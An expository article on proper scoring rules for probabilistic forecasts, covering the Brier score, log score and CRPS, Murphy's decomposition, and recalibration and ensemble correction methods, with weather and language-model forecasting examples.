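# Training models to improve the score of probabilistic forecasts, and how a scoring rule can be gamed

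## Probabilistic forecasts, proper scores and the parts of a score

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible outcome of a future event is. For an event that either happens or does not, such as rain in a town tomorrow, the forecast is one number between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as tomorrow's highest temperature, it is a distribution over the possible temperatures. Weather services have issued forecasts like these for decades. Epidemiologists, flood agencies, banks and energy companies use them too, and websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect them from the public.

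People grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a function that compares the stated probability with what happened and returns a number. A developer can train a machine learning model to improve this score, and the model may correct somebody else's forecast or produce its own. The developer hopes the score improves because the probabilities have moved closer to the truth. Training can also improve the score without bringing them closer, which amounts to gaming it, and to tell the two apart one has to know what the score measures.

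A single outcome can refute a probabilistic forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the day stays dry. The forecast may still have been exactly right, because a 0.6 chance of rain means that about four such days in ten stay dry. Forecasts between 0 and 1 therefore have to be judged over a long series, using their average score.

The "true probability" of an event depends on the information available. An observer who knew everything about the atmosphere would presumably give tomorrow's rain a probability very close to 0 or 1. For anyone else, the sensible standard is how often it rains on days that look the same given the information they have. A forecaster with better radar therefore has a different standard to meet, and two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same day without either being wrong.

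### Propriety

People worried that forecasters would play to the grading before there was a theory to deal with the problem. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the verification score than to work out the weather. A forecaster in that position may start "hedging" or "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier wanted a grading scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He doubted that this was possible in general, but it seemed possible to him in the special case of forecasts expressed as probabilities.

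The condition he was after now has the name propriety. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit its first clear statement to John McCarthy in 1956, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp. Treat the score as a loss, so that lower is better. (Some of the literature has it the other way round, and a developer who needs a reward to maximise simply flips the sign.) Let q be the true probability of the event, let p be the probability that the forecaster reports, and write S(p; q) for the loss that she should expect on average. The scoring rule is proper if

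S(q; q) ≤ S(p; q) for every p and q,

so that no other report has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The definition has two readings. If q is what the forecaster believes, propriety means that she cannot expect to gain by reporting something else, and economists use proper scores this way to elicit people's beliefs. If q is the true probability of the outcomes, propriety means that reporting q gives the lowest expected loss. The second reading makes a proper score usable for training because it doesn't require assuming that the model has beliefs.

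For an event with outcome y, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)². The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², and it fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs p², so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

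Squaring the gap matters because the plain distance |p − y| rewards exaggeration. Mitchell and Ferro work through this absolute error in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, citing 1967 work by the meteorologists Murphy and Epstein. Its expected value is p + q − 2pq, which for a fixed q is a straight line in p, so the minimum lies at one end of the scale. With q = 0.6 the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is 0.48 for an honest report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report of 1. The forecaster does best by reporting 1 whenever q is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected loss. Under the Brier score, exaggerating from 0.6 to 1 raises her expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40.

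In this literature, "hedging" means any report that differs from what the forecaster believes. That includes this kind of exaggeration, although in everyday speech the word suggests moving towards the middle. Brier, who had exaggeration in mind, thought a little experience with his score would convince forecasters who gave only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, that they were fooling nobody but themselves.

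Being proper is a much weaker property than being strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the example of the misclassification rate, which turns each probability into a yes or a no at one half and counts the mistakes. It is proper because honest forecasters cannot lower their expected loss by reporting a different probability. But if the true probability is 0.6, reports of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.99 all have the same expected loss of 0.4, so training a model on this score would not favour the correct report. This weakness matters somewhat in practice because the misclassification rate is the most common performance measure for yes-or-no prediction.

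### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −log p if the event occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not. It is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of 0, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Minimising the average log score is the same as fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics. Machine learning practitioners call this average cross-entropy.

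For a quantity on a continuous scale, the usual choice in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to a value of x or less, and let 1{y ≤ x} equal 1 if the outcome y turned out to be x or less and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

This is the Brier score again. Pick any threshold x, ask whether the outcome will fall at or below it, score the answer, and add up over all thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel also give an equivalent form, which is the handier one when the forecast consists of a set of sampled outcomes:

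CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, which stops a forecaster from doing well by always bunching the distribution around one value. Take a forecast that puts half its weight on 18 degrees and half on 20, and suppose the outcome is 19. The average distance to the outcome is 1, the average distance between two draws is also 1, and the CRPS is 1 − ½ = 0.5 degrees. The score comes in the units of the quantity itself, which people find convenient.

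Brier's original score summed the squared differences between forecast and outcome over all the categories, so "rain" and "no rain" each contributed. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the software package scoringrules, points out that this doubles the value for a yes-or-no event. His score therefore runs from 0 to 2 and the version used here from 0 to 1, which matters when comparing published Brier scores.

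### Expected loss and single results

The second line of the Brier proof splits the expected loss into two parts, and every proper score splits in the same way. The first part, usually called the entropy, is the loss that remains even when the forecaster reports the true distribution, and no report can reduce it. The second, usually called the divergence, is the extra loss from reporting something else, and it measures how far the report is from the truth. The table gives both for the three scores, following Waghmare and Ziegel, with G as the true distribution of a continuous quantity.

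| Score | Loss that remains at the truth | Extra loss from reporting something else |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| Log | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) | q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |
| CRPS | ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx | ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx |

The extra loss for the log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows much faster than the Brier score's extra loss when a forecaster is badly overconfident. If the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the Brier score adds 0.09 to an unavoidable 0.24, while the log score (in natural logarithms) adds 0.31 to an unavoidable 0.67.

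These results hold in expectation, so the better forecaster may still receive the worse score in any single case. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6, and one forecaster reports 0.6 while another reports 0.9. When the event happens, the first forecaster's loss is 0.16 and the second's is only 0.01, so the exaggerator scores better on six days out of ten. On the other four days, her loss is 0.81 and the honest forecaster's is 0.36. Her average loss is therefore 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecaster.

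The number of days needed to show this depends heavily on how far apart the two reports are. If the days are independent and the true probability is always 0.6, the expected gap between the two average scores reaches twice its standard error after about 43 days. If the report of 0.9 is replaced by one of 0.65, this takes about 1,500 days, because halving the error in a probability quarters the expected penalty but only halves the noise in the comparison. Small improvements to an already good forecast are therefore hard to see in a test set of a few hundred questions, even when the score is strictly proper and nobody is gaming it.

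### Murphy's decomposition

A forecast's divergence from the true probability would be an ideal measure of its quality, but nobody knows the true probability for each day, only the outcomes. We can, however, group the days on which the forecaster gave the same probability and look at how often the event occurred in each group. In 1973 Murphy used this grouping to divide the average Brier score into three parts, each with a plain meaning. According to *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017), his derivation was long and used quadratic equations and geometry. The paper offers a much shorter one. Applying the identity from the propriety proof twice gives another short derivation.

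Take a group of days that makes up a share w of the total, with stated probability p and observed frequency f. Within the group the event happened on a fraction f of the days, so the average Brier score is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². This is the expression from before with f in place of q, and it equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups gives

average Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f).

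Now consider a forecaster who reports the base rate b, the overall frequency of the event, on every single day. Her average score is b(1 − b). Splitting her days into the same groups and applying the identity again gives

b(1 − b) = Σ w(f − b)² + Σ w f(1 − f).

The last sum appears in both lines. Solving the second line for it and substituting into the first yields Murphy's result:

average Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)² + Σ w(p − f)².

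The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty. It depends only on the events and is largest when the event happens half the time. The sum with (f − b)² is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate days when the event is common from days when it is rare. It has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the loss. The sum with (p − f)² is the calibration error, which meteorologists usually call reliability. It is zero when the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the event happens on 30% of the days when she says 0.3, on 80% of the days when she says 0.8, and so on.

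Here is a case with numbers. A model issues only two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.1, for an event with a base rate of 0.30.

| Stated probability | Share of days | Observed frequency | Squared gap to stated probability | Squared gap to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |

The uncertainty is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The resolution is 0.40 × 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.06. The calibration error is 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036, all of it from the days when the model said 0.9. The average Brier score is therefore

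0.21 − 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.186.

The model scores slightly better than the constant forecast of 0.30. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this comparison to test whether a forecast is useful. A useful forecast should score below the uncertainty term, which happens when resolution exceeds calibration error. Here calibration error offsets more than half of the resolution, because the model identifies the risky days but overstates their risk.

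Replacing each 0.9 by 0.6, a step called recalibration, removes the whole calibration error. The groups, and therefore the resolution, stay the same. The score falls to 0.150, the lowest that relabelling can achieve. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that among all forecasts that give the same number to every day in a group, the group's observed frequency has the lowest average loss. This holds for every proper score, so a forecaster need not know which one will be used for grading.

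The exaggeration in the example also occurs in real forecasts. Brier reported 85 rain forecasts from the Weather Bureau. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 0.8 or higher, it rained about half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster knew something about which days would be wet but should adjust his scale.

Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that any strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, divides into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) develop a version for the CRPS in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. The sizes of the parts depend on the scoring rule. Under the log score, in natural logarithms, the constant forecast of 0.30 scores 0.611, the model's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.589, and its recalibrated forecasts score 0.464.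 Overconfidence therefore cancels about 85% of the resolution, compared with 60% under the Brier score.

### Calibration without information

A forecaster controls two parts of her score, calibration and resolution. Calibration is easier to obtain, but it is of little use on its own. As Arnold and colleagues point out, a forecaster who reports the base rate every day has perfect calibration and no resolution. Nobody could use her forecasts to decide which day to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart recall that Foster and Vohra established in 1998 that a procedure exists that is guaranteed to become calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes. The procedure needs only the record of past outcomes and no knowledge of the weather, so good calibration is no evidence that a forecaster understands what she is forecasting.

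A total score doesn't show whether a model lacks calibration or resolution. Suppose a second model forecasts the same event at 0.45 on half of the days and 0.15 on the other half, and the event occurs at the forecast frequency in each half. Its calibration error is zero and its resolution is 0.0225, so it scores 0.1875, almost the same as the overconfident model's 0.186. A simple correction would improve the overconfident model's score to 0.150, but no correction would help the calibrated model, which can improve only by learning to distinguish better between days.

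The parts of a score are hard to measure on real data because most models issue probabilities with many decimal places, so hardly any value occurs twice. If every group contains a single day, the observed frequency in each is 0 or 1, the recalibrated forecast matches the outcomes perfectly, and the entire score is counted as calibration error. The common remedy is to pool neighbouring probabilities into bins, but Siegert explains that the usual formula then describes a coarser forecast than the one the model issued, and its parts no longer add up exactly to the score. He prefers to define the parts as differences between the scores of three forecasts: the original, the original after recalibration by some sensible method, and a simple reference such as the base rate. Calibration error is the improvement from recalibrating, and resolution is the improvement of the recalibrated forecast over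 the reference. The sum is exact by construction, and the definition works for any score, but the results depend on the recalibration method and the reference chosen.

Siegert applies the recipe to forecasts of average European summer temperature for the 27 years from 1983 to 2009, each consisting of 24 simulated outcomes. After he subtracts a constant warm bias of 0.64 degrees, the average CRPS of the forecasts is 0.138 degrees, and further statistical recalibration lowers it only to 0.136. A reference forecast that uses the spread of all 27 summers scores 0.22, which gives a resolution of 0.079. Because Europe was warming over the period, a reference that starts from the previous summer's temperature does better, scoring 0.18, and the measured resolution falls to 0.043. Siegert fitted and tested the recalibration on the same 27 years for illustration, so even its small gain is probably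 overstated.

Such a forecast can be improved only by adding information. In the two-forecast example, suppose that a new measurement splits the days of the first group, on which the event happens 60% of the time, into equal halves with frequencies of 90% and 30%. A model that uses the measurement and states those frequencies has a resolution of 0.096, and its score drops from 0.150 to 0.114. Relabelling the old forecasts could not have achieved that score, because they gave both halves the same probability. Correcting the stated probabilities, by contrast, requires only a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and a second model can learn the correction from that record without knowing how the first model works.

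## Correcting an existing forecast with a second model

The smallest model that can make such a correction takes one probability and returns another. Most developers use Platt scaling, or logistic scaling, which dates from 1999. It works on the log odds of the forecast, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), a number that is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The corrected forecast is

p̂ = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

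where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds back into a probability. The slope a controls how extreme the forecasts are. With b at zero, a slope above 1 pushes every forecast away from 0.5, and a slope between 0 and 1 pulls it in. The intercept b raises or lowers all the forecasts together.

To fit a and b, a developer collects past forecasts with known outcomes and finds the values that give the lowest average log score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for a language-model forecaster. The fit is an ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts. In the previous section's example, events that the overconfident model forecast at 0.9 happened 60% of the time, and events it forecast at 0.1 happened 10% of the time. For that model, the fit gives a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of −0.90. This correction changes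 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves 0.1 unchanged, which lowers the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.150.

Temperature scaling drops the intercept and writes the slope as 1/T, where T is the "temperature". It is popular for neural networks with many output classes because one number corrects all of them. For a yes-or-no event, it adjusts forecasts symmetrically around 0.5, so lowering 0.9 raises 0.1 by the same amount. In the example, the best temperature changes 0.9 to 0.78 and 0.1 to 0.22, for a Brier score of 0.172.

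Both maps are strictly increasing as long as the slope is positive, so a day that had a higher forecast than another before the correction still has a higher one afterwards. The groups in Murphy's decomposition therefore do not change, and neither does the resolution. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, also stays the same. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not.

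*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows the effect of Platt scaling on seven language models. It lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training for the task, and by at most 0.007 for the three that had it. No model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. These small changes were presumably possible because each subject area had its own curve, and using different curves can reorder cases from different areas. After the correction, the best of the trained models had a Brier score of 0.171 and Claude Opus 5 had a score of 0.200, a gap due mostly to a difference in resolution.

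A large improvement can also start from a very poor forecast. In *Change My View?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B predicted whether participants in an online debate would award a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind. Scaling cut its Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238, which was still slightly worse than the reference forecast's score of about 0.231.

### Isotonic regression and the need for data

A logistic curve has only one bend, and real errors may not follow it. Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected forecast should never fall as the original rises. Suppose a forecaster uses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the event happens 10%, 50%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their combined frequency of 40%. It keeps merging groups until no frequency is out of order, which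 produces the non-decreasing map with the lowest Brier score on the past data.

This map can give two cases the same forecast but never reverse their order. If the merged groups actually differed, the forecasts lose some resolution. The method can also assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale. For example, if no event followed any of the lowest forecasts, it assigns them a probability of 0, and the log score becomes infinite the first time an event does follow one. Developers usually prevent this by limiting the output to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

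The smaller the error, the more data the correction needs. Fitting a curve of the right shape with k free parameters on n independent outcomes worsens the expected log score on new cases by about k/(2n), which is roughly 1/n for Platt scaling. Correcting a forecast from 0.65 to a true value of 0.6 improves the score by only 0.0054, so if that were the typical error, the fit would need about 190 outcomes before it stopped doing more harm than good. For the overconfident model above, recalibration improves the score by 0.125, and a few dozen outcomes are plenty. Isotonic regression improves more slowly with data. Ten times as much data cuts its excess squared error by a factor of between four and five, compared with ten for a correctly shaped logistic curve. It does better when the record is long and a logistic curve cannot fit the errors.

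The choice between isotonic regression and Platt scaling may hardly matter, even with thousands of outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrated forecasts made without a language model for 4,974 questions in chronological order, using only questions that had already resolved. Isotonic regression reached a Brier score of 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757.

### Averaging and extremising

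When several forecasts exist for the same event, the obvious second model is their average. Its advantage under the Brier score is exact. For forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on with average p̄, and outcome y,

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The average forecast therefore beats the typical individual forecast by the variance among them, whatever the outcome. It need not beat the best individual.

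Averaging several forecasts is useful for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts each question ten times independently, with a separate news search each time. On a set of questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, one randomly chosen run scored 0.1182 and the average of the ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. The median did about as well as the average. A language model that read the ten runs and picked the one it rated best scored 0.1191, worse than the average. Another that looked for disagreements among the runs and searched for evidence to settle them scored 0.1125, but the search added new information.

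Averaging has a side effect. Even if every forecaster is calibrated, the average generally isn't. Calibration implies that the covariance between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcome equals the variance of her probabilities. The covariance between the average and the outcome is then the mean of those variances. The best straight line for predicting the outcome from the average therefore has the slope

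mean of Var(pᵢ) / Var(p̄),

which exceeds 1 unless the forecasters all move in step, because averaging reduces variance. A slope above 1 means that the event frequencies are more spread out than the averages, so the averages are underconfident.

Averaging forecasts can give a probability that is too cautious, because each forecaster allows for her own ignorance and does not know what the others know. Suppose an event has a base rate of one half, and each of two forecasters finds a different clue that justifies 0.7. Each clue favours the event by 7 to 3. If the clues are independent given the outcome, their odds multiply to 49 to 9, so the correct probability is 0.84. The average is still 0.7, which would have been right if both forecasters had found the same clue.

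The remedy is to extremise the average, or push it away from 0.5. One common method averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a coefficient above 1. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as applying Platt scaling, without an intercept, to a geometric mean of the forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, proves that when forecasters have different amounts of information, their average on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds, is more likely than not, but not certain, to need extremising.

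Extremising makes the combined forecast worse when the forecasters share most of their information, or when each of them is already overconfident. It can also move the forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from one half. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and two forecasters with independent clues each say 0.3. Both clues raise the probability above the base rate, and the correct combination is 0.62. Multiplying the log odds of the average by √3 gives 0.19. The formula lowers the forecast because 0.3 is below one half, although in this case 0.3 is strong evidence for "yes". Combining the forecasts correctly requires measuring each one's distance from the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the term "anti-extremising" for the opposite correction, which moves the average towards the middle.

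Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on the average of ten runs, which scored 0.1140 uncorrected. They used a fixed coefficient of √3, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022, and also fitted the corrections to data.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremised average of log odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
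| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The middle column shows the results of fitting the coefficient on all questions but one, leaving out each question in turn. On this benchmark, fitting gained almost nothing over the fixed coefficient, and fitting on other questions lost nearly half of the improvement. Alur and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to a tendency to stay too close to 0.5, which language models probably acquire in training. Extremising also improved the aggregated forecasts of human experts, with a best coefficient of 1.72, so the cause cannot lie in language models alone.

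The same coefficient, √3, made a newer system's forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the Brier score on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026 rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper describes the input as a single run in one place and as an average of runs in another. If it was the average, the increase was larger, because the plain average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

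Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to correct existing forecasts. It read the probabilities and written reasoning for a cluster of about seven related questions, such as whether a candidate wins by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and returned a corrected probability for each. The training loss combined the Brier score with penalties for logical contradictions and for straying from the original forecast. The corrected forecasts scored 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. When the model read ten runs of the same question instead of the related questions, the improvement was 8.9%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning. The reasoning can show, for example, that a forecaster relied on an outdated poll, which a probability alone cannot. Simply averaging ten runs improved on the single run by 6.6%, and the difference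 between the two methods was within the range of chance (p = 0.21).

### Ensemble model output statistics

Weather services have corrected forecasts in this way for much longer. They run a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The centre of a raw ensemble may be off, for instance because the model's terrain is lower than the weather station, and its spread is usually too small.

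Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, corrects both at once. For temperature, the method first reduces the ensemble to its mean m and standard deviation s. It then forecasts a normal distribution with

mean μ = a + b·m and standard deviation τ = c + d·s.

The four coefficients come from past pairs of ensembles and observed temperatures. For each pair, the CRPS of the normal distribution has a closed form,

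CRPS = τ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/τ,

where y is the observed temperature and Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. A numerical search finds the coefficients with the lowest average CRPS, and the forecaster applies them to the next ensemble. Suppose that a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.9, and that tomorrow's ensemble has a mean of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The corrected forecast has a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7. The chance of more than 20 degrees becomes 19%, whereas a normal distribution with the raw mean and spread gives 2%.

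The appropriate distribution depends on the quantity being forecast. For rainfall, Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, used a skewed distribution that gives exactly zero rain a positive probability, and added the share of ensemble members with no rain as a predictor.

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, replaced the two straight lines with a neural network, which they say nobody had done for ensembles before. They used two-day temperature forecasts for 537 German weather stations from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The network produced the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and its training loss was the CRPS formula above. Its inputs included forecasts of other variables, such as cloud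 cover and soil moisture, and two numbers per station that it learned during training. The table gives the average CRPS in degrees for 2016, which they kept out of the training data.

| Method | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| EMOS, one fit for all stations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, one fit per station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EMOS per station, with selected extra predictors | 0.85 | 0.80 |
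| Quantile regression forest (averaged decision trees) | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Neural network with extra predictors and station data | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Simple corrections gave the largest improvements. A single EMOS fit for the whole country reduced the CRPS by about 14%, and separate fits for each station reduced it by another tenth. The neural network improved on the best older method by only 0.02 or 0.03 degrees. With nine years of training data, it was still the best method at nearly three quarters of the stations.

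The raw ensemble's spread was about half the size of its typical error, but the CRPS is not very sensitive to spread. For normally distributed errors around a correct centre, a forecast with half the right spread has an expected CRPS only 8% above the optimum. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from moving the centre. This agrees with a test in which Rasp and Lerch scrambled one input at a time in a network without the learned station numbers. The temperature forecast mattered most, followed by the altitudes of the station and of the model's terrain.

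Unlike Platt scaling, which only relabels forecasts, the better methods in the table use the station and the other weather variables to separate days that had the same temperature forecast, so they can also improve resolution. Machine learning models that generate whole ensembles themselves came later.

### What an online correction can guarantee

All these methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, asked what a second forecaster can guarantee without that assumption. Each day she sees the first forecaster's probability, knows all earlier forecasts and outcomes, and must give her own forecast before the outcome is known. She "calibeats" the first forecaster if, in the long run, her Brier score is lower than his by at least his calibration error.

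A very simple rule does it. When the first forecaster says 0.7, report how often the event happened on the earlier days when he said 0.7. Foster and Hart prove that after t days, with N possible forecasts, this rule's average Brier score exceeds the score of the first forecaster after perfect relabelling in hindsight by at most

N(ln t + 1)/t.

The bound shrinks to zero as the record grows, and it holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one designed by an adversary. The correction also preserves the first forecaster's resolution.

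The proof bounds the extra loss from using a running average instead of the final average. At the i-th use of a given forecast, the extra loss is at most 1/i, so over n uses it totals at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. Adding over the N forecasts and dividing by t gives the bound.

The guarantee takes longer to apply when there are more possible forecasts. The overconfident model from the previous section used only two forecasts and had a calibration error of 0.036. The bound falls below that error after about 390 days, and from then on the rule is certain to have improved the score. A forecaster with the same calibration error who uses every whole percentage from 0 to 100 would need about 32,000 days. These are worst cases, and the score usually improves much sooner on ordinary data. But if every forecast is a new number, the rule has no earlier days to average and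 can't improve the score, so the second forecaster has to round the forecasts first, which may lose some resolution.

The benchmark is also fairly weak, because it gives each forecast value one fixed replacement for the whole period. Suppose events forecast at 0.7 happen 50% of the time in the first year and 90% in the second. Perfect relabelling in hindsight replaces 0.7 with a single number, 70%, for both years. The theorem guarantees a score almost as good as that, but it doesn't guarantee that the corrected forecasts will follow the change.

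The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves. Foster and Hart give a second procedure that guarantees both calibeating and calibration, but it has to choose some of its forecasts at random. In later work, they construct a sequence of forecasts that calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper score. The simple rule, however, works for every proper score whose losses change at most in proportion to the change in the forecast. That condition excludes the log score, for which they use a modified version of the rule.

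### Small records and changed conditions

A correction most often fails because the developer learned it from too few cases or from the wrong ones. Forecast errors can differ between sources of questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics. A single correction curve for both sources would suit neither, but fitting a separate curve for each leaves fewer outcomes per fit.

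The usual solution is to use data from all the groups when fitting each one. That paper gives all sources the same slope and adds a separate offset for each, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits one curve to all the data and one to each group, then takes a weighted average of the coefficients. A group's own curve gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of outcomes in the group, so the weight is one sixth with 10 outcomes and nine tenths with 450.

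A forecaster often answers one question on several dates, and all those forecasts share one outcome. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, the correction is tested on an outcome it was fitted to. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges that its own historical test may be too optimistic for this reason. Keeping all forecasts on a test question out of the training data, and fitting only on questions that resolved before the forecast date, avoids the problem.

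To keep up with the seasons, Scheuerer refitted his rainfall model every day on the previous 30 days of data. A longer window gives steadier coefficients but reacts more slowly to the season, and even with 30 days some coefficients fluctuated implausibly. He therefore started each day's search from the previous day's coefficients and stopped it after one step. This deliberately left the fit to the training data incomplete, but the coefficients became smoother and the forecasts slightly better. For temperature, Rasp and Lerch found little difference between moving windows and a fixed training period.

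If only the base rate has changed, adjusting the intercept repairs the correction exactly. For example, if the odds of the event double while the forecasts on event days and on other days are distributed as before, the corrected odds should double too, which means adding log 2 to the intercept. A corrected forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.75. This requires an estimate of the new base rate, which takes far fewer outcomes than fitting a new curve.

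A correction may not work on questions from a new source. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested standard corrections on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, which was not the source of the training questions, and found that they made calibration worse. A calibrator built on a small language model did better, in a test run by its own designers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under changed conditions as a task for future research. Changing the underlying model can have the same effect as changing the questions, so a developer who upgrades the first model should test the old correction again before using it.

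An overall check can also miss an error in the cases that matter most. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel, 2026) shows that popular methods for recalibrating whole distributions can hide miscalibration in part of the range, such as extreme values. A temperature forecast may look well calibrated over the year and still understate the chance of a heatwave, because hot days are few and errors on other days offset the errors on hot ones. Wessel's method recalibrates the forecasts separately on ranges of outcomes that the user chooses, but it has fewer past cases to learn from when those outcomes are rarer.

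## What training on a proper score guarantees

Platt scaling, EMOS and Rasp and Lerch's neural network all get their coefficients in the same way. A computer searches for the values that give the lowest average score on past cases. This is minimum-score estimation, and it works equally well for a model that makes its own forecasts from raw data. Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the model, its parameters, and let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the event when its inputs are x. From n past cases with inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the developer picks the θ that minimises

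(1/n) Σ S(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If S is the log score, choosing the θ with the lowest average score is maximum likelihood estimation. As long as the outcomes are independent given the inputs, the model's probability for the whole record is the product of its probabilities for the individual outcomes, and maximum likelihood picks the θ with the largest product. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and dividing that sum by −n gives the average log score, so the θ with the largest product also has the lowest average score. Suppose a model with no inputs has to give the same probability to ten events, of which seven happen. A probability of 0.7 gives that sequence of outcomes a likelihood of 0.0022 and an average log score of 0.611, while a probability of 0.5 gives a likelihood of 0.0010 and a score of 0.693.

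### The argument and its premises

Write q(x) for the true probability of the event given the inputs. Under the Brier score, the expected loss of a model is

average of q(x)(1 − q(x)) + average of (f(x) − q(x))²,

which is the formula from the propriety proof, averaged over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the model, and it is zero when f(x) equals q(x) for practically every input. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result, which holds in both directions. Every strictly proper score has its lowest expected value only at the true conditional probabilities, and no other kind of score has this property for all possible distributions of inputs and outcomes.

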